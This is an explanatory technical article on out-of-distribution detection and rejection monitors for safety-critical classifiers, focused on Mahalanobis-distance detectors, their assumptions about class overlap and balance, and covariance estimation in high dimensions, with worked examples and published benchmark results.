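# Out-of-distribution detection for safety-critical classifiers when classes overlap and are unbalanced

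## What rejection does for a safety-critical classifier

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising, while a machine-learning model is running, inputs unlike the data the model learned from. It matters a great deal for classifiers, programs that assign each input to one of a fixed set of classes. For example, a classifier might label a camera image "pedestrian" or "cyclist", or a record of network traffic "normal" or "attack". A classifier works on features, the numbers that describe an input, such as the columns of a table or the activations of a neural network's next-to-last layer. It uses these features to compute a probability for each class it knows, then chooses the class with the highest probability. The probabilities of the known classes sum to one, so the classifier cannot answer "none of these", and a cat-or-dog classifier will label a picture of a frog as a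 cat or a dog.

When a classifier is part of a car or a railway, the surrounding system acts on its answer, and a wrong answer can injure people. The probability attached to the answer is a poor warning of such errors. *Fail-Controlled Classifiers* (Zoppi, Khokhar and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work showing that a common family of neural networks almost always assigns high confidence to inputs far from the training data. The paper's remedy is rejection, an idea from older safety engineering, which means withholding the classifier's answer so that the surrounding system can fall back on a safe action. The safe action depends on the system. A car can brake or hand control to the driver, and a train can stop after several missing answers in a row. An aircraft in flight cannot stop, so it has to be able to carry on without the answer.

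An in-distribution input comes from the same distribution as the training data. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from a different one, such as an object or attack of a class absent from the training data. Near OOD inputs closely resemble the known classes, while far OOD inputs hardly resemble them. For a classifier of road vehicles, an unfamiliar three-wheeled delivery van is near OOD and a chest X-ray is far OOD. An anomaly is a rare input that departs from normal behaviour, and it is not necessarily OOD. For example, a denial-of-service attack is an anomaly in network traffic, but it is in-distribution if the training data contained many such attacks.

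### Scores and thresholds

A detector computes an anomaly score for each input and rejects the input if its score exceeds a threshold. The score should be higher the less the input resembles the training data. One common score is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input lies from a class's mean in units of that class's spread.

Suppose twenty in-distribution inputs get the whole-number scores from 1 to 20, one each, and five OOD inputs get 12.5, 18.5, 19.5, 25 and 40. A detector that rejects scores above 19.2 rejects three of the OOD inputs and one of the in-distribution inputs. Its false-alarm rate, the share of in-distribution inputs it rejects, is 1 in 20, or 5%. It accepts the other two OOD inputs, so its FPR95 is 40%. FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs, and lower is better. To reject all five OOD inputs,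 the threshold would have to drop to about 12.2, where the detector would also reject eight of the twenty in-distribution inputs.

The other standard metric, AUROC, does not require a threshold. It is the probability that a random OOD input gets a higher score than a random in-distribution input, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the example, the OOD input has the higher score in 89 of the 100 such pairs, so the AUROC is 0.89. This is fairly high even though the detector let through two in five unknown inputs. A deployed system runs at one threshold, so FPR95 is usually closer to what an engineer needs to know, though even a 5% false-alarm rate may be far too high for a monitor that sees millions of network records a day.

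### What a monitor adds and what it costs

Neither metric takes account of whether the classifier's answer would have been right. Zoppi and colleagues keep their accounts in those terms. They call a classifier with a monitor attached a fail-controlled classifier, since it can be right, be wrong or withhold its answer. Write α for the accuracy of the classifier alone and ε for its misclassification probability, so that α + ε = 1. With the monitor in place, a share α′ of all inputs still gets a correct answer, a share ε′ still gets a wrong one, and the monitor withholds the answer for a share φ. Some of the withheld answers would have been correct (c) and some would have been misclassifications (m). Hence:

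- φ = c + m
- α = α′ + c
- ε = ε′ + m

A monitor of this kind cannot raise the classifier's accuracy, because it only withholds answers. A good monitor has a high m/ε, the share of errors it catches, and a high m/φ, the share of rejected answers that were wrong.

Zoppi and colleagues tested this on tabular data labelled normal or anomalous. The datasets included CICIDS18, which contains network traffic with six classes of attack, and MetroPT, which contains control-system data with air-leak and oil-leak failures. To simulate unknown inputs, they removed whole classes from the training data but left them in the test data. These were two kinds of password-guessing attack and the "infiltration" attacks in CICIDS18, and the oil leaks in MetroPT. Adding random noise, as they did with images, is risky in a table because the altered row may still belong to the original distribution or may now belong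 to another class. Unknown inputs made up 20% of the CICIDS18 test set and 12% of the MetroPT test set.

The monitor on CICIDS18 combined two checks and withheld the answer if either failed. A small decision tree judged whether the input belonged to the training distribution. The second check looked at the probability of the predicted class and rejected values below a cut-off, set so that about 15% of validation inputs would fall under it. The classifier was a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees. In percent of all test inputs, with the inner cells worked out from the published figures:

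| | Classifier right | Classifier wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer given | α′ = 73.30 | ε′ = 2.25 | 75.55 |
| Answer withheld | c = 14.37 | m = 10.08 | φ = 24.45 |
| Total | α = 87.67 | ε = 12.33 | 100 |

Rejection reduced misclassifications from 12.33% to 2.25% of all inputs, and about 3% of the answers still given were wrong. But the system withheld nearly a quarter of its outputs, and only 41.26% of those would have been errors. As a result, it also withheld about a sixth of all its correct answers.

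The results on MetroPT were very different. The decision tree alone, screening the outputs of an XGBoost classifier (an ensemble of trees in which each new tree corrects the earlier ones), cut misclassifications from 12.57% to 0.13%. It withheld 12.51% of outputs, more than 99% of which would have been wrong.

Much of the gap may depend on how the share of unknown inputs compares with the share of errors. In CICIDS18, unknown attacks made up 20% of the test set, but the random forest misclassified only 12.33% of it. Even if every error was on an unknown attack, the forest classified at least 38% of those attacks correctly, because "anomalous" is the correct label for an unfamiliar kind of attack. A perfect OOD detector would have rejected those correct predictions. In MetroPT, 12% of inputs were unknown and 12.57% of predictions were wrong, which suggests that XGBoost misclassified almost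 every oil leak as normal operation, so rejecting unknown inputs would remove mostly the same predictions as rejecting errors.

However, a decision tree must be trained on examples of both known and unknown inputs, and Zoppi and colleagues do not report what they used as the unknown examples. If they used the removed classes, the monitor had already seen the classes that were withheld from the classifier, and the MetroPT result would be much less impressive.

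On CICIDS18, the probability check alone, with a tuned cut-off, left the random forest with 3.90% errors while withholding only 9.71% of outputs, and 87% of the withheld outputs were errors. This is arguably the better option where needless rejections cause serious problems. But the results depend heavily on the cut-off and the data. With a fixed cut-off of 0.8, the same check rejected almost nothing, and errors stayed at 12.31%. The fixed cut-off withheld 62% of all outputs from logistic regression, a simpler classifier. On MetroPT, even the tuned cut-off only reduced the forest's errors from 12.57% to 11.44%.

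### The follow-up studies

The same group's longer study, also titled *Fail-Controlled Classifiers* (Khokhar, Zoppi and colleagues, 2025), described nine ways of building such a system and tested seven. It also reported the share of unknown inputs that each one rejected. An input checker made of many randomised trees rejected 83% of the unknown attacks in CICIDS18 and all of the oil leaks in MetroPT. Since that checker withheld 22.2% of all CICIDS18 outputs, its false-alarm rate on that dataset works out at about 7%. A cut-off of 0.8 on the random forest's own confidence rejected almost none of the unknown inputs in either dataset.

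In stacking, a further classifier takes the outputs of several fail-controlled classifiers, including their rejections, and makes the final decision. On the tabular datasets it rejected no unknown inputs, so it would score zero as an OOD detector. Yet it was the only design that raised accuracy, to nearly perfect on MetroPT, because it had learned that a rejection by one of those classifiers usually means an anomaly. This works only for two-class problems like these, where "anomaly" is itself one of the classes.

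*Design, framework and benchmark of safety monitors for black-box classifiers* (Khokhar, Zoppi and colleagues, 2026) describes SPROUT, a monitor that combines nine measures of uncertainty. Some use only the classifier's probabilities, such as the highest one or how evenly they are spread. Others use the input, such as how many features fall outside their usual range, or how badly an autoencoder (a network that learns to compress and rebuild its inputs) rebuilds it. The rest compare the prediction with those of other classifiers, or with the labels that the classifier gives to the nearest training examples. A final classifier, the adjudicator, uses these measures to accept or reject the prediction. For tables with labelled training data, the group trained the adjudicator on more than 13 million predictions from 26 datasets, then applied it to five others.

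SPROUT worked best with logistic regression on SDN20, another set of network attacks. The classifier alone was wrong 22.63% of the time, and SPROUT withheld 22.64% of its outputs, including every error. On Food-101, a set of food photographs, SPROUT reduced the errors of the image network AlexNet from 16.69% to 3.28%. On two other image sets the gain was small, and classification took four to five times as long.

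SPROUT's results concern errors in general, because the study held no classes out as unknown. In its adjudicator for labelled tables, comparisons with other classifiers carried about 87% of the weight, and the two measures based only on how unusual the input is carried about 5%. That low weight is to be expected when there are no unknown classes to catch, so it is weak evidence about how useful such measures are when a new attack appears.

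### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

A monitor can succeed at rejecting OOD inputs but fail at rejecting wrong answers, or the reverse. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) measures how much these two goals differ. It uses the true labels to simulate a perfect OOD detector, which rejects every OOD image and accepts every in-distribution one, and counts how many of a network's errors the detector catches. The experiments cover two network designs and 27 test collections built from three standard image sets.

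When the OOD images showed objects of unknown classes, the perfect detector still missed more than 7% of the network's errors in the median case, because the network also misclassified some familiar-looking images. The detector missed more errors when the images were altered (brightened, blurred or pixelated) or deliberately changed to fool the network, and it also rejected many correct answers. In one example, brightening the images lowered the network's accuracy by about 13 percentage points, but more than 80% of its answers were still correct. Whether such images should count as OOD is partly subjective.

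Guérin and colleagues conclude that researchers should judge monitors by the errors they catch. Their finding that the rankings of six monitors changed with the choice of target is a strong practical argument for this. They also found that monitors work better when fitted without the training examples the network misclassifies. In a simple monitor that draws boxes around the training features, this raised the share of errors caught from 75% to 77% with no loss of precision. Their premise that a network can never be right about an input of an unknown class holds for cats and dogs but not for "normal or attack", as the CICIDS18 figures show.

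There is also a case for rejecting some correct answers. A test set measures errors only on the kinds of input that someone thought to include, so it provides no evidence for a correct answer to an input from outside those kinds. Safety assurance, the discipline of showing that a system is acceptably safe before and during its use, depends on such evidence. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) describes the discipline's main tool, the safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by documents and test results, that the system meets its safety requirements. Engineers use the requirements on the whole vehicle to work out what each component, such as a pedestrian detector, has to guarantee. These claims hold only within a stated operating domain, the conditions for which the developers designed the system, so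 an out-of-distribution detector's first task is to detect when the system has left that domain.

Rejection's second and harder job is to handle the gaps between what a model has learned and its operating domain. Hodge and colleagues illustrate these gaps with a traffic-sign classifier. In a car built for Europe, a Chinese sign is outside the domain, while a rare European sign is inside it but may have appeared in too few training images for the model to learn it. The safety case therefore has to include monitoring throughout the system's life, a record of violations, and a plan for responding to each alert, because a rejection protects people only if something acts on it.

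Hodge and colleagues add a further gap, which arises when the model fails to learn a particular sign because of how its developers set up the training. The sign's features may look ordinary, so a detector that measures only distance from the training data will usually accept it. A check on the answer itself must then catch the mistake.

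## How density-based rejection works and what it assumes

For each known class y, density-based rejection estimates a class-conditional density, p(x|y), which is high where inputs of that class are common. The detector rejects an input if its density is low under every class. The standard version models each class as a Gaussian, a bell-shaped distribution over many features, and uses the Mahalanobis distance to measure how improbable an input is.

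*A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee et al., 2018) introduced this detector for deep neural networks. It can be added to a trained classifier without retraining, and its basic form needs no examples of unknown inputs.

### The algorithm

1. Run the N training inputs through the network and record the features x of each one.
2. For each class k, average the features of its Nₖ training inputs to get the class mean μₖ.
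3. Subtract from each training input the mean of its own class, μ(yᵢ), and compute one covariance matrix from all these deviations: S = (1/N) ∑ᵢ (xᵢ − μ(yᵢ))(xᵢ − μ(yᵢ))ᵀ. This matrix describes how much each feature varies within a class and how the features vary together.
4. For a new input x, compute the squared Mahalanobis distance to every class mean: dₖ²(x) = (x − μₖ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − μₖ).
5. Take the smallest of these as the anomaly score: m(x) = minₖ dₖ²(x).
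6. Reject the input if m(x) is above a threshold, which is usually set to accept 95% of in-distribution inputs.

For example, suppose a classifier knows two classes, A and B, and uses two features. The training inputs are (1, 1), (3, 1), (5, 3) and (7, 3) for class A, and (7, 1), (9, 1), (11, 3) and (13, 3) for class B. The class means are (4, 2) and (10, 2). Within each class, the first feature has variance 5, the second has variance 1, and their covariance is 2. Inverting this covariance matrix shows that an input that differs from a class mean by u in the first feature and v in the second has a squared distance of u² − 4uv + 5v² from that mean. For a Gaussian class with two features, 95% of inputs have a squared distance below 5.99 from the class mean, so 5.99 is a natural threshold.

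| New input | Squared distance to A | Squared distance to B | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (8, 4) | 4 | 40 | 4 | accept |
| (4, 4) | 20 | 104 | 20 | reject |
| (7, 2) | 9 | 9 | 9 | reject |
| (6, 3) | 1 | 37 | 1 | accept |

By straight-line distance, (4, 4) is only 2 units from the mean of A, while (8, 4) is 4.5 units from A and 2.8 from B. The Mahalanobis distance instead ranks (4, 4) as farther away, because the two features rise together in the training data. The input (8, 4) is high in both features for a member of A, which fits that pattern, but (4, 4) is high in only one. *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (2025) shows in its formulas that a deviation counts for more in directions where the classes vary less. In this example, a deviation in the classes' narrow direction counts about 34 times as much as an equally long one in their wide direction.

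The inverse S⁻¹ is therefore the part of the method most likely to cause problems. If some direction has almost no variance, tiny deviations along it produce very large distances. *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026), which applies the detector to recordings of brain activity, adds 0.00001 to the diagonal of S before inverting it, to keep the calculation stable. Atypical training inputs cause a different problem. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) illustrates how they can stretch S towards unknown inputs, which shortens the distances computed for those inputs.

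### Early results and later benchmarks

Lee and colleagues tested the detector on small colour images. For their headline result, they trained a ResNet, a common type of image network, on the 100 classes of photographs in CIFAR-100 and used pictures of scenes from another collection, LSUN, as the unknown inputs. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the detector rejected 90.9% of the unknown images, compared with 45.6% for ODIN, the best earlier method.

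Lee and colleagues achieved this only after adding two refinements to the six steps. They altered each image slightly to reduce its distance to the nearest class, which tends to separate known from unknown images. They also combined the scores from several layers of the network using learned weights. For a ResNet trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, with photographs of house numbers as the unknown inputs, the six steps alone rejected 54.5% of the unknown images, compared with 86.6% for ODIN and 96.4% for the six steps with both refinements.

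The refinements also needed tuning, and for the main results Lee and colleagues tuned them on images from the same out-of-distribution dataset as the test images. When they tuned on deliberately altered in-distribution images instead, the detection rate for LSUN fell from 90.9% to 56.6%. ODIN's rate fell to 31.6%, so the new method still detected more, but a monitor for unforeseen inputs can only be tuned the second way.

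Later tests were much less favourable. In the benchmark *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), the detector's AUROC for near OOD images was 0.587 on CIFAR-100 and 0.554 on ImageNet-1K, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes. Using the classifier's highest class probability as the score gave 0.803 and 0.760. This baseline also scored higher in the other six comparisons, which covered near and far OOD images across four training sets.

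However, those networks were all ResNets. For features from vision transformers, a newer type of image network, the Mahalanobis distance and a variant of it perform best on the OpenOOD benchmark, according to *A Bayesian Nonparametric Perspective on Mahalanobis Distance for Out of Distribution Detection* (Linderman, Chen and Linderman, 2025). Performance evidently depends heavily on the choice of features. The length of the feature vectors also matters, since the detector tends to miss unknown inputs whose vectors are short. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) rescales every vector to the same length, which brings the features closer to the Gaussian model and improves detection across many networks and datasets.

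### From a density to a distance

The density of in-distribution inputs is a weighted sum over the K known classes. The weight wₖ is the class's prior, the share of inputs that belong to it. If every class is Gaussian with the same covariance matrix, the density of class k is C·exp(−½dₖ²(x)), where the constant C is the same for all classes. Hence:

log p(x) = log C + log ∑ₖ wₖ exp(−½dₖ²(x))

The smallest-distance score simplifies this by dropping the priors and replacing the sum with its largest term. If the classes are equally common, dropping the priors doesn't change how inputs rank, because each wₖ is 1/K and every input's log density changes by the same amount. If the priors are unequal, it can change which inputs look most anomalous.

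The cost of replacing the sum is also easy to work out. With the priors gone, the sum is at least as large as its largest term and at most K times as large, so:

−½m(x) ≤ log ∑ₖ exp(−½dₖ²(x)) ≤ −½m(x) + log K

The error is therefore at most log K, and it reaches this maximum only when the input is equally far from all the classes. In the example above, the error at (7, 2), midway between the two means, is log 2, or 0.69. At (8, 4), where A is much closer than B, it is less than a ten-millionth.

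In squared distance, the error is at most 2 log K, which is 4.6 for ten classes and 9.2 for a hundred. For a network with 512 Gaussian features, the squared distances of in-distribution inputs from their own class means have a standard deviation of 32, so an error of this size usually makes little difference. It could matter more for tabular data with only a few features.

A bounded error can still reverse the ranking of two inputs. Ray (2026), in *Don't Collapse Your Features*, derives the same bound but wrongly concludes that thresholding the smallest distance is equivalent to thresholding the density. In the example, (1.1, 2) scores 8.41 and (7, 2) scores 9, so the detector treats (7, 2) as more anomalous. But the density is higher at (7, 2), because both classes contribute to it.

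Morteza and Li (2021) make this distinction correctly in *Provable Guarantees for Understanding Out-of-distribution Detection* and propose using the full sum. On real images, the full sum performed almost the same as the smallest distance. Averaged over six collections of unknown images, the FPR95 for CIFAR-10 was 37.21% with the full sum and 36.96% with the smallest distance, and for CIFAR-100 it was 57.03% and 57.01%, respectively.

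The same Gaussian model also shows why the classifier's own probabilities are a poor substitute for a density. They depend only on how the classes compare with each other, so anything that makes an input less likely under every class by the same factor cancels out. Morteza and Li illustrate this with two classes on a line, with means at −2 and 2 and a standard deviation of 1. Inputs at 0 and 4 are both two standard deviations from the nearest mean, but the classifier's highest probability is 50% at 0 and almost 100% at 4. At 8, where the density is very low, it is even closer to 100%.

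Lee and colleagues used this connection to justify the Gaussian model, since Gaussian classes with a shared covariance produce probabilities of the same form as those a standard network computes in its last layer. But a network can also compute such probabilities from features that are not Gaussian, so the form of the probabilities doesn't show that the features are Gaussian. Lee and colleagues also found that assigning each image to the class with the nearest mean was about as accurate as the network itself. This shows that the class means are informative, but gives little information about the outer edges of each class, where a detector has to draw its threshold.

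### The four assumptions

The formulas assume that classes are Gaussian and share a covariance matrix, but the classes' covariances often differ. Linderman and colleagues compared the covariance matrices of the 1,000 ImageNet classes in a vision transformer's features and found that they differed by more than chance would explain. Recent methods such as *MahaVar* (2026) still use a single matrix, which is easier to estimate than one for each class. Even if the Gaussian model is right, four further assumptions affect how well the detector works or appears to work.

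**Known classes lie far apart.** The score relies on this assumption to justify replacing the sum with its largest term. When the assumption fails, the log K bound limits the error. Separating the known classes more strongly does not necessarily help. Ray trained a network with an extra penalty that pulled each class into a tighter cluster. Classification accuracy improved, but the average AUROC for unknown images fell from 0.948 to 0.937. This is weak evidence of harm, since one rerun of the version without the penalty, using a different random seed, scored only 0.921.

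**Unknown inputs lie far from the known classes.** The score also relies on this assumption, which matters much more. In the example, the input (6, 3) has a score of 1, while every training input scores 2. If an unknown class had its mean there and the same covariance as A and B, the detector would accept about 87% of its inputs. Computing the density exactly would not help, because the true density is high there. Most of the harm from overlap therefore comes from unknown inputs that lie among the known classes, rather than from overlap between the known classes.

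No detector can be perfect if known and unknown inputs can have the same features. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) proves that such overlap can make the best possible detector impossible to learn. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) constructs a detector for cases where a fixed minimum distance separates the two kinds of input. Gaussian distributions have no outer limit, so they always overlap, and the amount of overlap is what matters in practice.

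In practice the separation is often poor. In a note on a method that trains networks to separate their classes, the German organisation appliedAI (2022) observes that real classes typically do not form compact clumps far from each other. Performance also varies widely with the type of unknown input. In Morteza and Li's CIFAR-10 experiments, the Mahalanobis detector accepted 13% of the images of house numbers but 68% of the scene images from Places365.

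To detect near-OOD inputs, *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (2021) fits one more Gaussian to all the training data together and subtracts an input's squared distance under that Gaussian from its distance to each class. This reduces the influence of variation that all the classes share, and it raised AUROC by up to 15 percentage points on a set of genetic sequences. Linderman and colleagues show that the resulting score closely approximates the odds that an input belongs to a known class rather than a new one, but their proof assumes that the known classes are equal in size and have widely spread means.

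**Known classes have similar numbers of training samples.** The score also relies on this assumption, which makes dropping the class priors harmless. Standard benchmarks often satisfy it by design. CIFAR-10, for example, has 6,000 images in each of its ten classes.

**The test set holds as many anomalies as normal inputs.** This assumption is part of the evaluation rather than the detector, because an input's score does not depend on the rest of the test set. Detection accuracy, one of the metrics used by Lee and colleagues, explicitly assumes an equal mix. A detector that accepts everything would score 50% on such a test, but 99.9% if only one input in a thousand were OOD. *OpenOOD* (2022), the earlier version of the benchmark, explains that AUROC avoids this dependence on the mix because it compares pairs of one normal and one OOD input.

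Another common metric, AUPR, does depend on the mix of OOD and in-distribution inputs. It averages precision, the share of flagged inputs that are flagged correctly, over all thresholds. In *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a benchmark of medical images, the same scores from the Mahalanobis detector on one collection of surgical images gave an AUPR of 99.49% for flagging OOD inputs and 1.10% for flagging in-distribution inputs. An AUPR as low as 1.10% is possible only if in-distribution images made up no more than about 2% of the test set, so the 99.49% mostly reflects how common the OOD images were.

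### Guarantees for Gaussian mixtures

Morteza and Li also studied how distance, dimension and the number of classes affect detection when the Gaussian model is exactly right. The known classes are equally common and share a covariance matrix, and the unknown inputs form one more Gaussian with the same covariance. The score is G(x) = ∑ₖ exp(−½dₖ²(x)), which is proportional to the density and lies between 0 and K. Let D be the average of G over in-distribution inputs minus its average over unknown inputs, and let αₖ be half the Mahalanobis distance between the mean of the unknown inputs and the mean of class k. They prove that:

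- the average of G over unknown inputs is at most ∑ₖ [qₖ + exp(−½αₖ²)], where qₖ is the share of unknown inputs at least αₖ from their own mean
- D is at most ∑ₖ αₖ

The bound on the average comes from dividing the unknown inputs into two groups. An unknown input within αₖ of the unknown class's mean must be at least αₖ from the mean of class k, so class k adds at most exp(−½αₖ²) to its score. For any other unknown input, class k adds at most 1. As the unknown class moves away from all the known ones, the bound falls to zero, so unknown inputs get very low densities on average. The bound on D implies that the difference in average scores disappears as the unknown mean approaches all the known means.

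These guarantees are quite limited. They concern average scores, while FPR95 depends on how the scores spread around the average. The bound on D is small only if the unknown class is close to every known class. An unknown class that lies on top of one known class but far from the others would be very hard to detect, yet the bound would be large. The bound on the average is weak in high dimensions. With 512 features and an unknown mean 10 units from each known mean, αₖ is 5, but unknown inputs typically lie about 23 units from their own mean. Nearly all of them are then farther out than αₖ, so the bound is no better than K, the highest value G can take.

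Morteza and Li's simulations are more informative about error rates. They placed the known means at equal distances from the unknown mean and gave the detector the true means and covariance. FPR95 fell as this distance grew. It rose as they increased the number of features from 100 to 1,000 with the distance fixed at 10, and as they increased the classes from 10 to 100 with 512 features.

The effect of dimension is easiest to see with a single known class. With d features, the squared distance between the class mean and one of the class's own inputs averages d, with a standard deviation of √(2d). For unknown inputs centred 10 units away, the average is 100 higher. That is about 7 standard deviations with 100 features, but only 2.2 with 1,000. The detector had the true means and covariance, so estimation error did not contribute. The extra features added noise without moving the unknown class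 farther away. Features that help to distinguish unknown inputs would increase the distance and could improve detection.

Morteza and Li prove that D shrinks as classes are added. But at the distance of 10 used in their simulation, going from 10 to 100 classes reduces D by only about one part in a billion, far too little to explain the higher error rate. A more likely explanation is that with more known classes, an unknown input has more chances to fall unusually close to one of them. Their image results fit this pattern, with a much higher FPR95 for CIFAR-100 than for CIFAR-10. However, the CIFAR-100 network was also a much less accurate classifier, with a test error of 24% compared with 5%.

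## Why class densities are hard to estimate in many dimensions

In Morteza and Li's simulations, the detector used the true class means and covariance matrix. A real detector has to estimate them from training inputs, and the covariance matrix is much harder to estimate than the means. For d features, it contains d(d + 1)/2 separate numbers. ResNet-101, a large version of the ResNet image network, produces 2,048 features, so its covariance matrix contains 2,098,176 separate numbers, while a class mean contains only 2,048.

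CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class. The images in one class supply about 10.2 million feature values, or roughly five for each distinct entry in that class's covariance matrix. CIFAR-100 has 500 images per class, which supply only about one value for every two distinct entries.

When a class has fewer samples than features, its estimated covariance matrix has no inverse, so the Mahalanobis distance is undefined. A set of n samples can vary around its mean in at most n − 1 directions, so 500 samples with 2,048 features show no variance in at least 1,549 directions. Software often substitutes a pseudoinverse, which ignores those directions, and the detector then misses any deviation along them. *Modeling the Distribution of Normal Data in Pre-Trained Deep Features* (2020) warns that the covariance estimate is already unstable when the number of features is smaller than n but still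 a non-negligible fraction of it.

### Why new inputs look too far away

Maciejewski, Walkowiak and Szyc (2022), in *Out-of-distribution Detection in High-dimensional Data Using Mahalanobis Distance*, studied this instability with simulated data. They drew equal numbers of training and test inputs from the same Gaussian, with uncorrelated features of variance 1, and fitted a mean and covariance matrix to the training inputs. The test inputs lay farther from the fitted mean than the training inputs did, and with 5,000 inputs in each set, the gap widened as the number of features grew. The minimum covariance determinant, an estimator designed to resist outliers, made the gap larger, even with more than five samples per feature.

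The size of the gap follows from the formulas. Let x̄ be the mean of the training inputs and S their covariance matrix. The average squared distance of the training inputs is:

(1/n) ∑ᵢ (xᵢ − x̄)ᵀ S⁻¹ (xᵢ − x̄) = trace(S⁻¹S) = d

Over the n training inputs, the squared Mahalanobis distance averages d, the number of features. This holds for any data, because the sample covariance S is computed from those same inputs. For new inputs, S⁻¹ is too large on average. If the data are Gaussian, its expected value is n/(n − d − 2) times the true inverse covariance, so the average squared distance of a new in-distribution input is about d·n/(n − d − 2). With 2,000 features, the training average is 2,000, but the average for new inputs is about 3,336 when n is 5,000 and about 2,222 when n is 20,000.

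The excess comes from directions in which the training inputs happen to vary too little. If every true variance is 1, the variances along the sample matrix's principal directions spread from (1 − √(d/n))² to (1 + √(d/n))² under the Marchenko–Pastur law, which *A Random Matrix Theoretical Approach to Early Event Detection Using Experimental Data* (2015) applies to monitoring data. For d = 2,000 features and n = 5,000 samples, this range is 0.14 to 2.66. The distance divides by these variances, so a deviation in the narrowest direction gets about seven times its proper weight.

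Under the Gaussian model, a threshold that accepts 95% of the 5,000 training inputs would reject practically every new in-distribution input. With 20,000 training inputs, it would still reject about 95% of new ones. The remedy is to set the threshold on in-distribution inputs not used to fit the model.

A correct threshold fixes the false-alarm rate, but unknown inputs must still be far enough away to be detected. Maciejewski and colleagues estimated that, with 2,000 features, an unknown input must have a fitted distance above about 62 when n is 5,000 and about 50 when n is 20,000. These unsquared distances mark the upper end of the range for new in-distribution inputs, whose distances average about 58 and 47, respectively.

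### Noise that remains when the covariance is known

Maciejewski and colleagues then simulated unknown inputs by shifting the Gaussian's mean by a distance r. For 2,000 features, 5,000 training inputs and r = 8, they concluded that the Mahalanobis distance could not distinguish unknown inputs from known ones. With 50,000 training inputs, their measure of the difference between known and unknown inputs rose from 39 to 154.

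That measure, a t-statistic, exaggerates the benefit of more training data. It compares two averages and grows with the square root of the number of test inputs, and the larger simulation also had ten times as many test inputs. Dividing by that square root gives 0.55 for the smaller simulation and 0.69 for the larger, which correspond to AUROCs of about 0.71 and 0.75. So the detector was poor but better than chance with 5,000 training inputs, and only slightly better with ten times as many.

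More data cannot help much here because most of the difficulty has nothing to do with estimation. It is the same effect of dimension as in Morteza and Li's simulations, and it remains when the detector knows the true mean and covariance. With r = 8 and 2,000 features, the shift adds r² = 64 to the average squared distance, which is about one standard deviation (63). For unit-variance Gaussians, the AUROC is approximately:

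Φ( r² / √(4d + 4r²) )

Here Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The formula gives 0.76 for 2,000 features and almost 1 for 10. The shift is eight standard deviations long, so if it lay along one feature, a detector using only that feature would almost never miss it. The Mahalanobis distance also includes the random variation in the other 1,999 features, which makes the shift much harder to detect.

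Estimating the covariance multiplies the quantity inside Φ by roughly √(1 − d/n). The table shows approximate values under the Gaussian model for 2,000 features and a shift of 8.

| Training inputs | Average squared distance of new in-distribution inputs | False-alarm rate if the threshold accepts 95% of training inputs | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 3,336 | about 100% | 0.71 |
| 20,000 | 2,222 | 95% | 0.75 |
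| 50,000 | 2,083 | 39% | 0.75 |
| Covariance known | 2,000 | 5% | 0.76 |

Even with the covariance known, a detector with a 5% false-alarm rate would reject only about 27% of the unknown inputs. A larger shift is much easier to detect because the signal grows with the square of r. At r = 32 the shift adds 1,024, and Maciejewski and colleagues found that errors in the fitted model no longer mattered.

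They also found that unknown inputs are much easier to detect if their features are correlated differently from those of known inputs. They gave 1,000 of the known inputs' 2,000 features a correlation of 0.5 and left the unknown inputs uncorrelated. With 20,000 training inputs and r still at 8, the t-statistic rose from 95 to 1,278. The differences between correlated features vary little among known inputs, so the larger differences in uncorrelated inputs stand out. The change in correlation alone adds about 1,000 to the average squared distance, compared with 64 for the shift in the uncorrelated case. This is a strong reason to keep the full covariance matrix when there is enough data to estimate it.

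### The comparison with local outlier factor

An alternative is to skip the density model and compare each input with its nearest training inputs. Local outlier factor (LOF) does this in four steps:

1. Find the k training inputs nearest to the new input x.
2. For each neighbour y, take the distance from x to y, or the distance from y to its own k-th nearest neighbour if that is larger.
3. Average these distances and take the inverse, which gives the local density at x.
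4. Divide the average local density of the neighbours by the local density at x.

An input in a typical position scores about 1. If the average distance in step 3 is 6 for x and 2 for each of its neighbours, x scores 3.

Maciejewski and colleagues compared LOF with the Mahalanobis distance on two simulated classes, using one covariance matrix for both classes and shifting the unknown inputs by 8. With 2,000 features and 1,000 training inputs per class, the Mahalanobis distance was near chance, with an AUROC of about 0.50, while LOF scored above 0.80. With 10,000 training inputs per class, LOF's results hardly changed, and the Mahalanobis distance came much closer to matching LOF.

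The near-chance result is a worst case because 2,000 training inputs can vary in at most 1,998 directions after subtracting two class means, so the shared matrix had no inverse. The factor √(1 − d/n) also falls to zero as n approaches d. The simulation suits LOF particularly well because LOF uses straight-line distance, which is correct when features are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Even so, LOF's score is somewhat higher than the 0.76 that the exact Mahalanobis distance should reach, and the Gaussian calculation does not explain why.

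High-dimensional noise also affects LOF. For a typical input among 1,000 others drawn from a 2,000-feature Gaussian, the average distance to the others is about 63 units and the nearest neighbour is about 60 units away, only a few percent closer.

### Mixed results on real images

Maciejewski and colleagues also tested five distances on image features. They used a ResNet-101 trained on CIFAR-10 and a DenseNet-169 (1,664 features) trained on CIFAR-100. The table gives the AUROC for two kinds of unknown image, photographs of house numbers and near-OOD images from the other CIFAR set.

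| Distance | CIFAR-10 network, house numbers | CIFAR-10 network, CIFAR-100 images | CIFAR-100 network, house numbers | CIFAR-100 network, CIFAR-10 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight-line distance to class mean | 0.930 | 0.874 | 0.752 | 0.733 |
| Variances only, separate for each class | 0.866 | 0.863 | 0.859 | 0.698 |
| Full covariance, shared by all classes | 0.911 | 0.782 | 0.818 | 0.657 |
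| Full covariance, separate for each class | 0.893 | 0.859 | 0.813 | 0.694 |
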